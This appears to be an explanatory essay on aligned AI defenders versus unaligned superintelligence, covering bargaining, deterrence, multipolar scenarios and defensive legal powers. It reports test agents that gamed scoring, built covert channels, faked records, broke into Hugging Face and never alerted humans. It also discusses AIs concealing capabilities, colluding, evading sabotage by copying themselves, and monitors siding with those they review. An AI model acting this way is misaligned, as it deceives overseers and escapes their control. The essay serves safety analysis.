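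Defenders could limit the damage by putting small, proven programs between the AI and anything dangerous. Such a program might block a mass deletion or a change to a power station until two people had approved it, however sure the AI was. Lohn notes that these delays reduce productivity somewhat, which an owner can choose to accept for security. In a fast conflict they would also slow the defenders' response, so owners would have to decide in advance which actions the AI could take without approval.

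## Could threats win what force could not?

Owners would also have to decide in advance how their AI should respond to threats. An unaligned AI that can't defeat the defenders may still be able to hurt them so badly that they would rather meet its demands than be attacked.

Christiano gives an extreme case in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, in which 1% of all agents threaten to destroy the world unless the other 99% split their resources evenly with them. The majority can't copy this strategy, because it values the world it would be threatening to destroy. If it believes the threat, handing over 49 of its 99 units of resources is better than losing them all. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case, since nobody in her game can destroy anything.

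The threat can work without anyone carrying it out, in which case the world survives intact and the more reckless side ends up with half of it.

### The price of peace

Political scientists analyse such disputes with the bargaining model of war, best known from a 1995 article by James Fearon. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is almost always some way to divide them that both would prefer to fighting. *Freeing Thucydides* points out that this is true even when one country is almost certain to win, because that country can demand terms that reflect its strength and avoid the losses of war.

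Suppose an aligned defender and an unaligned attacker are in dispute over 100 units of resources. The defender would win a war with 99% probability but lose 30 units in the fighting. Fighting would cost the attacker 1 unit. On average, war is then worth

0.99 × 100 − 30 = 69 to the defender

0.01 × 100 − 1 = 0 to the attacker

The defender does better by conceding anything up to 31 units than by fighting, and the attacker does better by accepting anything above zero. The most the defender would pay depends far more on the harm it expects than on its chance of winning:

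| Defender's chance of winning | Defender's losses in the fighting | Most the defender would concede |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30 | 31 |
| 99.9% | 30 | 30.1 |
| 99% | 60 | 61 |
| 99% | 5 | 6 |

Becoming ten times less likely to lose the war saves the defender less than one unit.

The model doesn't determine where between 0 and 31 the defender's concession will fall. If both sides bargain equally well, a standard solution splits the gain from avoiding war evenly, and the defender gives up 15.5. An attacker that is more patient, or better at committing to a demand, could get nearly all 31. Mohseni (2026) stresses in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. A deal can therefore be peaceful and waste nothing, yet leave one side worse off than if it had never met the other.

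The attacker's threat also has to be believable. In the example, the attacker is indifferent between fighting and going away with nothing. If it lost 2 units by fighting instead of 1, war would be worth −1 to it, and a defender who knew this could safely refuse its demand. Christiano's 1% have the same problem, because destroying the world would also destroy their own share. They would have to convince everyone that they would do it anyway, for instance by building a weapon that goes off automatically unless the others give in.

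### Why the two sides might fight anyway

If a deal is always better than war, wars need an explanation. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (online 2025, print 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's two main explanations to AI. He argues that AI and humanity would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win, and unusually bad at making promises the other side could trust.

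Disagreement about who would win a war can leave no deal that both sides would accept. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the resources in dispute. If each side thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, war is worth 40% of the total to each, and they can agree on any split that gives both at least that much. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each wants at least 56%, which adds up to 112%, so no split can satisfy both.

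Goldstein gives many reasons to expect such disagreement. Nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI test into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. The two sides may reason differently from the same evidence. Some leaders may also see AI as a tool that could never fight back, and so put their own chance of victory at 100%.

Both sides would have reasons to hide what they can do. An AI that proved its strength by revealing a software flaw could no longer exploit that flaw once the defenders fixed it. Mohseni adds that if people stop any AI they know to be highly capable, even an aligned AI may hide its abilities to keep running. In that case, concealment would not show that an AI was unaligned.

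Current models already give misleading signals in games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played out simulated nuclear crises. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time. It went further than it had signalled 70% of the time in the middle range and 60% of the time at the highest levels. The games had no real consequences, so they are weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do, but they do show that an opponent who learns to trust signals when the stakes are low can be misled when the stakes are high.

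*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games, a defender is worse off with a well-informed AI on its side, so sharing information may not settle such questions between two superintelligences. In an invented example, half of all defenders are strong and half are weak. An attacker that can't tell them apart would gain 10 units by attacking a weak one and lose 15 by attacking a strong one. It would lose on average, so it doesn't attack. If each defender then gets an honest AI that can prove how strong its owner is, the strong defenders' AIs do so. The attacker concludes that the defenders whose AIs stay silent are weak, and attacks them. The defenders would be safer if their AIs had all committed to silence beforehand.

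### Promises and limits

Even two sides that agree about their odds of winning may fight if those odds are about to change. An AI that expects to be much stronger next year can promise to respect today's deal, but people have little reason to believe it will keep that promise once it could demand more. So they may attack while they can still win, and the AI may attack first because it expects them to. Goldstein considers sudden jumps in capability especially dangerous. When power shifts gradually, the two sides may be able to keep adjusting the deal, as Fearon argued in later work.

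Some concessions would change the balance of power. If people let an AI improve itself, they make it a stronger opponent in the next negotiation, and if an AI accepts an off switch, it becomes a weaker one. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the AI. Giving an attacker computers to avert an attack also shifts power. If the attacker demands a tenth of the defender's remaining computers every year, the defender will have less than half of its original supply after seven years.

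Once a war has started, the two sides may also fail to limit it. Human armies have sometimes spared cities or refrained from using poison gas because each side could recognize the limit and expected the other to respect it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such limits focal points. Goldstein worries that an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory that people could spare in return. Its data centers may even be inside human cities. In his illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, it makes sense to hold back only if the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same.

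He suggests creating focal points on purpose. For example, people could publish a list matching each human city with a cluster of the AI's computers, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. Both sides would then know which cluster the AI would lose if it destroyed a given city.

Goldstein limits his argument to AI with roughly human-level power. He thinks bargaining models don't apply to a much stronger AI, just as they don't apply to people stepping on anthills. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, his LessWrong introduction to the paper, wrote that learning to negotiate with humans would be a small part of the ants' survival problem. But if people have aligned superintelligences about as capable as the attacker, the two sides are close enough in capability for the models to apply. These superintelligences might also understand each other better than people and AI would.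 If so, whether they can trust each other is a bigger worry than whether they can predict each other.

### Refusing to pay

Defenders could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. If an attacker makes threats only to get paid, and knows that the defenders will never pay, it has no reason to threaten them. This holds even if the attacker doesn't fear death. An AI that would let defenders delete it in exchange for more paperclips still gains nothing by destroying the world if that produces no paperclips.

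The policy fails against an attacker that would rather fight than get nothing. If the attacker in the example lost only 0.5 units by fighting, war would be worth a net 0.5 to it. A defender that refused to concede anything would then lose an average of 31 units in the war, when it could have kept the peace by conceding slightly more than 0.5. A more careful defender would offer an attacker about what it could expect to get by fighting, but nothing extra for the harm it could do, so the attacker would gain almost nothing from its ability to do harm. But the defender would have to know the attacker's real prospects, which the attacker would have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

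The attacker may also have committed first. If it has set its weapon to go off automatically unless the defenders give in, and then learns that they have promised never to do so, neither side can back down. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs could let others verify their commitments, perhaps with tools that examine their inner workings. This would help the defenders prove that they will not give in, but it would also help an attacker prove that it is not bluffing.

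An AI that follows instructions can refuse to give in to a threat only as long as its owners do. An attacker holding a city hostage would address its demands to the owners, who might order the AI to comply. Their refusal would be more believable if they ordered the AI never to give in and gave up the power to change that order, but they could not then correct the policy if it turned out to be a mistake.

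Even if refusing threats is the best policy on average, a single failure can be disastrous. If 1% of attackers carried out their threats after a refusal, the chance that at least one of fifty attackers would do so is about 40%. That risk may be acceptable when the threat is to shut down a power station, but not when it is to kill everyone.

### Taking away the means

Defenders would concede less to keep the peace if they limited the damage an attacker could do. In the example, cutting their losses from 30 units to 5 reduces the most they would concede from 31 to 6. This is the most dependable reply to threats because it works whatever the attacker wants and whether or not it cares about surviving. Better air filters and secure power grids therefore protect people from blackmail as well as from attack. If a weapon can't be stopped once it is released, the defenders would have to keep the attacker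 from getting it at all.

Taking a weapon from an attacker is more dangerous than keeping the attacker from getting one, because the attacker may use the weapon before losing it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar dilemma, in which people choose whether to trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Either peace or war can be stable, depending on which one each side expects the other to choose. Defenders would therefore do best to act before an AI has a serious weapon, or to disarm it in a way it doesn't notice until it is too late to respond.

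Defenders also have to deny an unaligned superintelligence other kinds of leverage. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence threatened with shutdown might break into critical systems or steal sensitive information to gain bargaining power.

### Making a deal

Giving in to an attacker's threats is different from offering an unaligned AI a share of the future in exchange for peace. An AI with a 1% chance of winning everything might accept a guaranteed 2%, and the defenders would keep almost all of their resources, so both sides would be better off than if they fought.

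*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a young AI that people could still shut down. They let it grow into a superintelligence in exchange for its promise to spend a large fraction of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. The article argues that the AI would probably break this promise, because it would be unlikely to value promise-keeping for its own sake.

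This is a strong argument against a deal in which people give up their power first and collect their share later. It is much weaker if aligned superintelligences remain far stronger than the unaligned one. They could give the unaligned system what they promised in small instalments and stop if it broke the deal, so it would have a selfish reason to keep its own promises. It would also need a reason to trust the aligned systems, which could go back on the deal at any time. A reputation for keeping such bargains might help if the aligned systems expected to meet more unaligned ones.

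Mohseni's model shows how the terms could get worse if the AI outgrew everyone else. Once an AI neither needs people nor cares about them, people can stay as well off as they were before AI only if they could destroy a large enough share of what the AI could produce. Suppose they need 5% of all resources to stay that well off and could destroy 10% of the AI's potential output, so a deal is possible. If that potential output then grows tenfold while the damage people can do stays the same, they can destroy only 1% of it, and the AI has no selfish reason to leave them their 5%. Mohseni recommends that people set up ways to bind AI to future terms while they can still halt its development. But those commitments would have to hold an AI that might later outthink whoever enforces them.

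The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, whose view Mohseni discusses, argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. This is plausible for an AI whose wants are limited, but an AI that can always use more land and energy would have a reason to take them from people.

The defenders can compromise even with an AI that doesn't care about surviving, because they can offer it something else it wants, such as paperclips. But the AI has to want something they can give, so they can't compromise with one that wants everybody dead. And if they offer generous terms for peace, people who want a particular unaligned goal to succeed might build more AIs with that goal to collect the reward.

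### Deterrence and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Defenders could also threaten to punish an attack, but a small attacker has little to lose. An AI that holds 1% of the world's resources can lose only that 1%, even if it could destroy thirty times as much. If it doesn't mind being deleted, defenders have to threaten something else it values, such as its factories or its chance of ever making paperclips. An AI with copies hidden in many places might not fear losing those either, since a surviving copy could try again.

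The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI is meant for states. Hendrycks and colleagues call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that this ability to retaliate, known as a second-strike capability, played a central role in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union from total war.

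Under MAIM, if one state tries to gain dominance through AI, the others sabotage its project before it has attacked anyone. They might secretly corrupt its training runs at first, and bomb its data centers if that fails. Each state knows that the others would do this, so none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the AI superpowers are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they want states to say clearly what would provoke which response, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see what goes on inside.

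Critics doubt that the threat is believable. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues also say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists.

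A defense of MAIM in AI Frontiers replies that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. Rendall and colleagues partly agree, saying a state might risk nuclear war if it saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Both sides could be right, since states might hesitate while sabotage was still fairly safe and then panic once it had become extremely dangerous. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that there is a significant risk of such a war shortly before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because that state couldn't credibly promise not to abuse its power.

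MAIM could still make unaligned superintelligence less likely by discouraging governments from rushing. But it works by threatening governments, and those threats may not deter an unaligned AI in one of their data centers. If the AI expects sabotage, it has a reason to behave well until it has copied itself elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such an AI could send its code and engineering instructions to governments with little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. Bombing its original data center would then come too late. Earlier sabotage might stop the AI, but only by destroying it before it spread.

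Aligned systems would face the same threat. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state with a highly capable AI to be a direct threat to its rivals' survival, whether the state controls the AI or has lost control of it. Rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage an aligned superintelligence that gave its owner a commanding lead, even though Barak expects such a lead to keep people safe. They would have less to fear if several countries shared the lead.

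## Is humanity safer with one superintelligence or with many?

If several countries shared the lead, the world would probably contain several superintelligences, and some of them might be unaligned. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with many superintelligences than with one. They compare a unipolar outcome, in which a single superintelligence shapes the future, with a multipolar outcome, in which several do, by cooperating or fighting with each other. What they call the polarity problem is to work out how likely a unipolar outcome is, given that somebody has built at least one AGI that plans strategically and seeks power.

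### One system or twenty

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AGI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being aligned, whereas if a large population survives, about a tenth of it will be aligned. They prefer the large population, because the aligned tenth could speak and fight for people.

Most people would prefer a guaranteed tenth of the world's power to a 10% chance of all of it, since a tenth might be enough to live on very well. But Taylor's theorem guarantees nothing to a side with only a tenth of the power, so the aligned systems might not keep their share.

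With a small number of systems, it is uncertain that even a tenth will be aligned. If there are 20 systems and each has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that none is aligned is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, which leaves an 88% chance that at least one is. It is almost certain that at least one is unaligned, because the probability that all 20 are aligned is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

| Chance that each system is aligned | At least one of 20 is aligned | Most of the 20 are aligned | All 20 are aligned |
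|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | under 0.001% | practically zero |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 41% | under 0.001% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 82% |

The first column also shows the chance that a single superintelligence would be aligned. If one aligned defender is enough to protect everybody, having 20 systems instead of one raises a 10% chance of safety to 88%. But 20 systems are always worse than one if a single unaligned attacker is enough to destroy everybody. In that case, even if each system has a 99% chance of being aligned, there is an 18% chance of disaster.

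Neither extreme seems likely if the systems are about equally powerful, because a lone system, whether aligned or unaligned, would face 19 opponents. The outcome of an ordinary contest of strength probably depends more on whether most systems are aligned. Having many systems then helps if alignment usually works and hurts if it usually fails. But if any one system could release a weapon that nobody can stop, such as a mirror bacterium that kills most plants, all 20 would have to be aligned or under guard.

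Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people might survive even if most of the systems were unaligned, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. Whether this works for the aligned systems depends on how the unaligned ones divide. If 18 unaligned systems split into two equal camps, two aligned systems could decide which camp has a majority, and both camps would have reason to offer people something. If the 18 split 12 to 6, the larger camp has a majority without the aligned systems and doesn't need them.

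A world with many superintelligences could also have many wars. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry that people could become civilian casualties of a long conflict between AIs, even if many of the AIs were aligned. Twenty systems form 190 pairs. If each pair independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a catastrophic war in a given year, the chance of at least one such war would be about 17% a year. A lone superintelligence would have no rival of equal strength to fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if lasting conflict is likely enough, people might do better to accept the one-time risk that a single superintelligence is unaligned.

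### Surviving the first attack

Nobody may get to choose between one and many. The first AGI to become powerful might destroy its rivals before they can defend themselves, and the two philosophers model this as a race. The leader needs a certain time to plan and carry out an attack. The second system starts later, by a period they call the lag, and then needs some time to build a defense. The leader wins, and the outcome is unipolar, if

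attack time < lag + defense time

The formula doesn't include how quickly AGIs become powerful, because the model assumes that this takes both systems equally long. The formula also shows that the defender has to prepare faster than the attacker to make up for starting late.

In one of their examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defense takes 50 and the lag is 51. The leader attacks on day 100, one day before its rival would have been safe. If scarce resources made both preparations take half as long again, the attack would come on day 150, but the defense would be ready on day 126. The lag wouldn't change, so slowing both sides down would help the one that started late. (They don't specify the unit of time, but days make the example easier to follow.)

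If the lag is likely to be months and attacks take only days, the leader almost always wins. One illustrative set of probabilities of this kind gives at least a 92% chance of a unipolar outcome. If the lag averages 15 days, attacks average 30 days and defenses average 3 days, with modest uncertainty about each, the chance is only about 0.3%.

Being able to win doesn't mean that the leader will attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60, and a failed attack at 50. It should attack if its chance of success is above 20%:

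(60 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 20%

If rivals could punish a failed attack so severely that the leader valued that outcome at 0, the leader would attack only if its chance of success were above 60%. A leader that lost nothing by failing would attack if it had any chance of success. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failure costly, for instance by letting AIs depend on each other for trade. They also recommend keeping each AGI unsure whether it is the leader, because an AGI that attacks while another is ahead may leave itself undefended.

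More rivals should make the leader more cautious too. If it has a 90% chance of defeating each of 19 rivals, and the results are independent, its chance of defeating them all is about 14%. It would also have to divide its resources among 19 attacks.

The philosophers suggest that AGIs should know less about each other's capabilities, so that none can be confident of winning. Goldstein's own work on war with AI gives a reason to think this could backfire, since two sides that know little about each other can both be overconfident. The draft avoids the problem by assuming that the AIs can't bargain.

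In the model, the second superintelligence to arrive is also protected, whatever its goals. If the leader is unaligned and the newcomer is aligned, people want the newcomer to survive. If the leader is aligned and the newcomer isn't, people would want the leader to attack early. With a 10% rate of alignment, protecting newcomers makes sense because the leader is probably unaligned. With a 99% rate, the protection would mostly restrain aligned leaders from defending people.

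Many AIs could survive by defending themselves perfectly against each other while the people around them had no defense. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein based their model on computer security, where a good enough defense might keep an AI safe permanently. They think a conflict between AIs and humanity would be more like a conventional war, which the model doesn't describe.

### When systems share flaws

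All of these calculations treat each system's chance of being aligned as independent of the others'. In practice, developers read the same research, train on much of the same text and hire from each other. Some systems may be copies of one model or trained on its outputs, so a flaw in that model could reach all of them.

In the extreme case, all 20 systems rely on a single training method that works for all of them or for none. If the method has a 10% chance of working, there is a 10% chance that all 20 are aligned. Twenty systems are then no safer than one, because the chance of having at least one defender is 10%, rather than the 88% it would be if each system had an independent 10% chance of being aligned.

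A small shared risk can matter more than large separate ones. Suppose each of the 20 systems has a 90% chance of being aligned. If their failures are independent, the probability that most of them are unaligned is less than one in a million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that makes all of them unaligned, and that their other failures are independent, with each system's overall chance of being aligned still 90%. The probability of an unaligned majority rises to about 5%. However, the chance that all 20 are aligned also rises, from 12% to 32%, because the failures bunch together. Similarity between systems therefore helps if the main danger is a single attacker, but it makes relying on an aligned majority riskier.

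Some alignment researchers expect the first AGIs to be so alike that their number hardly matters. On this view, the main danger is that nobody will know how to build an aligned system, rather than that a few people will build unaligned ones in a mostly aligned world. The shared flaw could also be subtler than an attempt to take over. If every system were better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, than goals that are hard to describe, competition between them wouldn't correct the bias. People who cared about the hard-to-describe goals would slowly lose influence everywhere.

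The case for similar systems is that a method for aligning one would probably work on the rest, and researchers who found a fault could repair it in every copy. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that a more varied population might be harder to align for this reason. They also admit that starting more AGI projects, which would shorten the lag between them, would make it harder for humanity to decide not to build dangerous systems or to catch the ones it had built.

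Variety could make humanity safer because an attacker would have to work out how to defeat each rival separately. If all 19 rivals in the earlier example had the same weakness, one successful attack could defeat them all, and the leader's chance of total victory would be 90% instead of 14%. Varied systems might also have more to offer each other in trade, which would give them a reason to keep the peace.

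People may be able to get some of the advantages of both one superintelligence and many, because systems can have similar goals without having the same weaknesses. Developers could share a well-tested alignment method but run their systems on different hardware and software, which would make it harder for one attack to disable every defender. Different hardware and software wouldn't help if the shared alignment method failed, so at least some of the systems watching for trouble should probably be aligned using a different method.

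### Cooperation at Hugging Face

An unaligned majority is most dangerous if its members work together. They could do so without sharing long-term goals, since people who could shut them down would be an obstacle to all of them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far that AI agents can organise themselves on a large scale without anybody telling them to.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is the researcher who argued with Barak about mirror bacteria. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

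OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills. It meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave messages for one another in shared software. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

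The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. They could already produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed an automated judge would read their records and disqualify them. Hundreds of them broke into a company unrelated to the test, partly to find out how to fool this judge. OpenAI wasn't using such a judge, so the agents could have just submitted their answers.

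The agents quickly became more organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of their work to others. The agents developed rules for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. The rules didn't always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, heard none and went ahead.

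Some agents also took risks that could benefit only the others, running experiments likely to ruin their own tasks because the results might help agents who were still working. One agent hesitated to give up its large remaining budget until others urged it to, and then reasoned that its own chance of success was already close to zero. Wijk and colleagues saw no clear cases of agents benefiting from the group's work without contributing.

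This looks like solidarity, but self-interest explains much of it. An AI that classified the reasoning of 100 agents who joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or returning favours. (An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.)

OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

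### Copies and rivals

About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents often understood very short, cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because they were so similar and had similar tasks. Superintelligences built by rival companies might find it harder to understand each other, let alone trust each other.

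Training had also encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI teaches its models to divide work among several agents using a dedicated tool. Its researchers later found in the training records that agents had occasionally improvised other channels, and that training had then rewarded them for it. During one of the training runs behind the research model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became much more common. A company that trained its models differently might see less of this, but people have reported similar improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

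The agents also had very little to fight over. If one found a way to fool the scorer, the others could use it too without lowering anyone's score. Superintelligences deciding who gets the Earth's energy would have more to fight over, because the others couldn't use any energy that one of them took.

Rivals could still resemble the agents at first. Unaligned superintelligences might all want to remove human oversight, just as the agents all wanted to remove the scorer. They could cooperate until it was gone and only then have to divide what was left. The attack makes the initial cooperation more believable, at least among similar systems. It provides no evidence about how the division would go, or about whether fear of it would stop rivals from cooperating in the first place.

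The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence about how well superintelligences would cooperate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wasted a lot of effort, saw patterns in random crashes and never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. Much better planners might cooperate more effectively, but they might also be better at seeing when to betray each other.

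### Would one AI report another?

People with many AIs could ask them to watch each other. If any member of a conspiracy might give it away, larger conspiracies should be harder to keep secret. If 100 members each had an independent 1% chance of warning people, the chance of at least one warning would be 63%.

At Hugging Face, no agent tried to alert a human, though many recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to go along with parts of it, and one declined to take part at all. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, and the agent that had proposed the plan obeyed. When Wijk and colleagues had an AI search all the records, it found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human. Some of them thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one.

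If each of 1,200 agents had been 1% likely to raise the alarm, independently of the others, the chance that all stayed silent would have been about one in 170,000. Either the true rate was far lower, or the agents' choices weren't independent. Both are plausible for copies of the same model reading the same messages. A thousand copies may therefore provide little more protection against a conspiracy than one.

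The silence may be weaker evidence of how AIs with an explicit duty to report would behave. OpenAI later ran the automated reviewer from its public products on some of the records, and it flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such tests when given the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI produced both results itself, after it knew what to look for.

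When Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and the AI reading the record didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewing the same behaviour suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved. The investigators found no evidence that either AI was lying, but they couldn't rule it out, because copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack and the records might have encouraged the model to side with them.

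An AI that monitors others is only as reliable as the evidence it sees. In at least 7% of the records, agents had managed to fake some of the entries showing what they had done. All the fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer, not people. An agent better at faking entries could give an honest reviewer a false record.

An unaligned superintelligence might also volunteer as a defender. It could do excellent work against ordinary criminals, protect its allies by overlooking their actions, and quietly neglect any defense that might later be used against it, as Kokotajlo suggested in his reply to Buterin. It could even expose an unaligned rival, which would remove a competitor and win people's trust.

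People could make such alliances less stable by rewarding AIs for informing on each other. Two unaligned systems planning a takeover would then each risk the other reporting the plan first. Systems from competing developers would probably be better informers than copies of the same system, since they are less likely to share a flaw and their owners would gain from exposing a competitor. But the same reward would give an unaligned system a reason to falsely accuse an aligned one. An informer would therefore have to provide evidence that people could check without relying on its word, and a superintelligence might be able to fake such evidence.

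## What powers would the defenders need, and who would hold them?

An informer's evidence helps only if somebody has the power to act on it. How much power the defenders need depends on the offense-defense balance. If people could survive an attack and then defeat the attacker, the defenders can wait until it strikes. If the first attack would be fatal, they have to act earlier, when they know less, so they will interfere with more people who have done nothing wrong.

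### From air filters to a ban on rivals

Defensive powers range from measures that hardly bother anyone to control over everybody's research:

| Power | What the defenders do | When they would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening targets | Repair software, filter air, guard laboratories | Always useful, and enough by itself if the targets can withstand a surprise attack |
| Watching for attacks | Inspect network traffic, test sewage for new diseases | The targets hold out for a while, but fall unless somebody responds |
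| Monitoring computing power | Record who owns advanced chips and what large data centers run | An attacker with enough resources would win, but can't gather them unseen |
| Shutting down suspect systems | Switch off an AI on evidence that it may be dangerous | Nobody could stop an attack once it began, but dangerous systems show warning signs |
| Preventing all rival development | Forbid everyone else to build superintelligence | One unaligned system could win quickly, and nobody would recognise it in time |

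Monitoring computing power affects few people as long as dangerous AI needs enormous data centers. Suppose training such a system takes 100,000 advanced chips today and the number halves every year. After ten years, about 100 chips would be enough. Inspectors could visit every building with 100,000 chips, but to find 100 they would have to search ordinary offices. Monitoring would become more intrusive and less reliable every year, so defenders could depend on it permanently only if small systems stayed too weak to win.

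Defenders who shut down suspect systems have to accept that some will be harmless. Suppose ten of a million advanced AI systems are unaligned, and a test catches 99% of unaligned systems but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test would flag about 10,000 systems, only about ten of them unaligned. With a few months, the defenders could investigate them all. If any of them might attack within minutes, the defenders would have to switch them all off, including about a thousand harmless systems for each dangerous one.

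A country may need different powers against different dangers. Air filters and early warning might be enough for an ordinary airborne disease, but somebody has to prevent people from making mirror bacteria in the first place. Even strong powers can be narrow. To reduce biological risk, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it.

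### Five legal forms

Aligned systems act for people who must obey the law, so what the systems may do depends on who runs them. otto.barten and Martin describe five legal forms a defensive AI could take. Their fictional AI, LogiCore-7, is a useful test of each form. It hid copies of itself in neighbouring systems and got into the controls of partner warehouses.

A security company may defend its clients' machines. It could delete LogiCore-7 from a client's network, but it would have few legal options if the next copy was on the computers of a warehouse that had never hired the company.

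The police have wider powers, but only within their own state and only once somebody breaks the law. They could act against LogiCore-7 because it had broken into industrial controls, but they could do nothing about an AI that gained power entirely through lawful persuasion, or one that never entered their territory.

An army can act abroad within the law of war, but typically can't act against its own country's citizens. If it bombed a foreign data center to destroy one of the copies, that country might see this as an act of war. A security service could try to delete the copy secretly, but this might break local law and would carry a similar risk of escalation if anyone found out.

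The last form is a sovereign, an AI that has taken over the functions of a state and closely advises its leader. It could presumably do anything the constitution permits. It would also be the most dangerous of the five if it were unaligned. If it didn't answer to political leaders, it might have to seek a democratic mandate itself.

A defender's options also depend on the owner of the suspect system. If the owner realises that her AI is out of control, she can give anyone permission to stop it. But if she doesn't believe that it is dangerous, or wants it to take over, perhaps only the police could act, and only after the AI had broken the law.

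An unaligned AI can ignore the law. It can spread to any server it manages to break into, and hire people with stolen money. otto.barten and Martin therefore think a law-abiding defender starts with a major handicap. They consider the law a fairly hard limit, because a powerful AI that broke it even slightly might provoke a huge backlash. In the extreme case, the AI could continue only by taking over the world itself. They also doubt that aligned systems could deprive unaligned ones of income by doing all the profitable work first, since theft is profitable and law-abiding systems wouldn't steal.

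Lawful defenders have advantages of their own, such as legal access to money and staff, public trust, and the cooperation of the authorities. When Calif found the flaw in Java, it could openly ask governments and large companies for help, whereas a criminal would have had to keep the flaw secret. Courts can also widen a defender's powers. In 2021, a court allowed the FBI to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned American computers before telling the owners.

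These advantages are greatest in a slow conflict, where the defenders have time to get warrants, persuade owners and change the law. During an attack that lasts a few hours, an AI that needs nobody's permission may benefit more from that freedom than the defenders do from their allies. Legislators could approve emergency powers in advance, but otto.barten and Martin warn that looser rules for defensive AI could themselves become a threat.

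### The vulnerable world

Bostrom makes the best-known case for the more intrusive powers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If the urn contains one, people will eventually draw it, and they won't be able to uninvent it.

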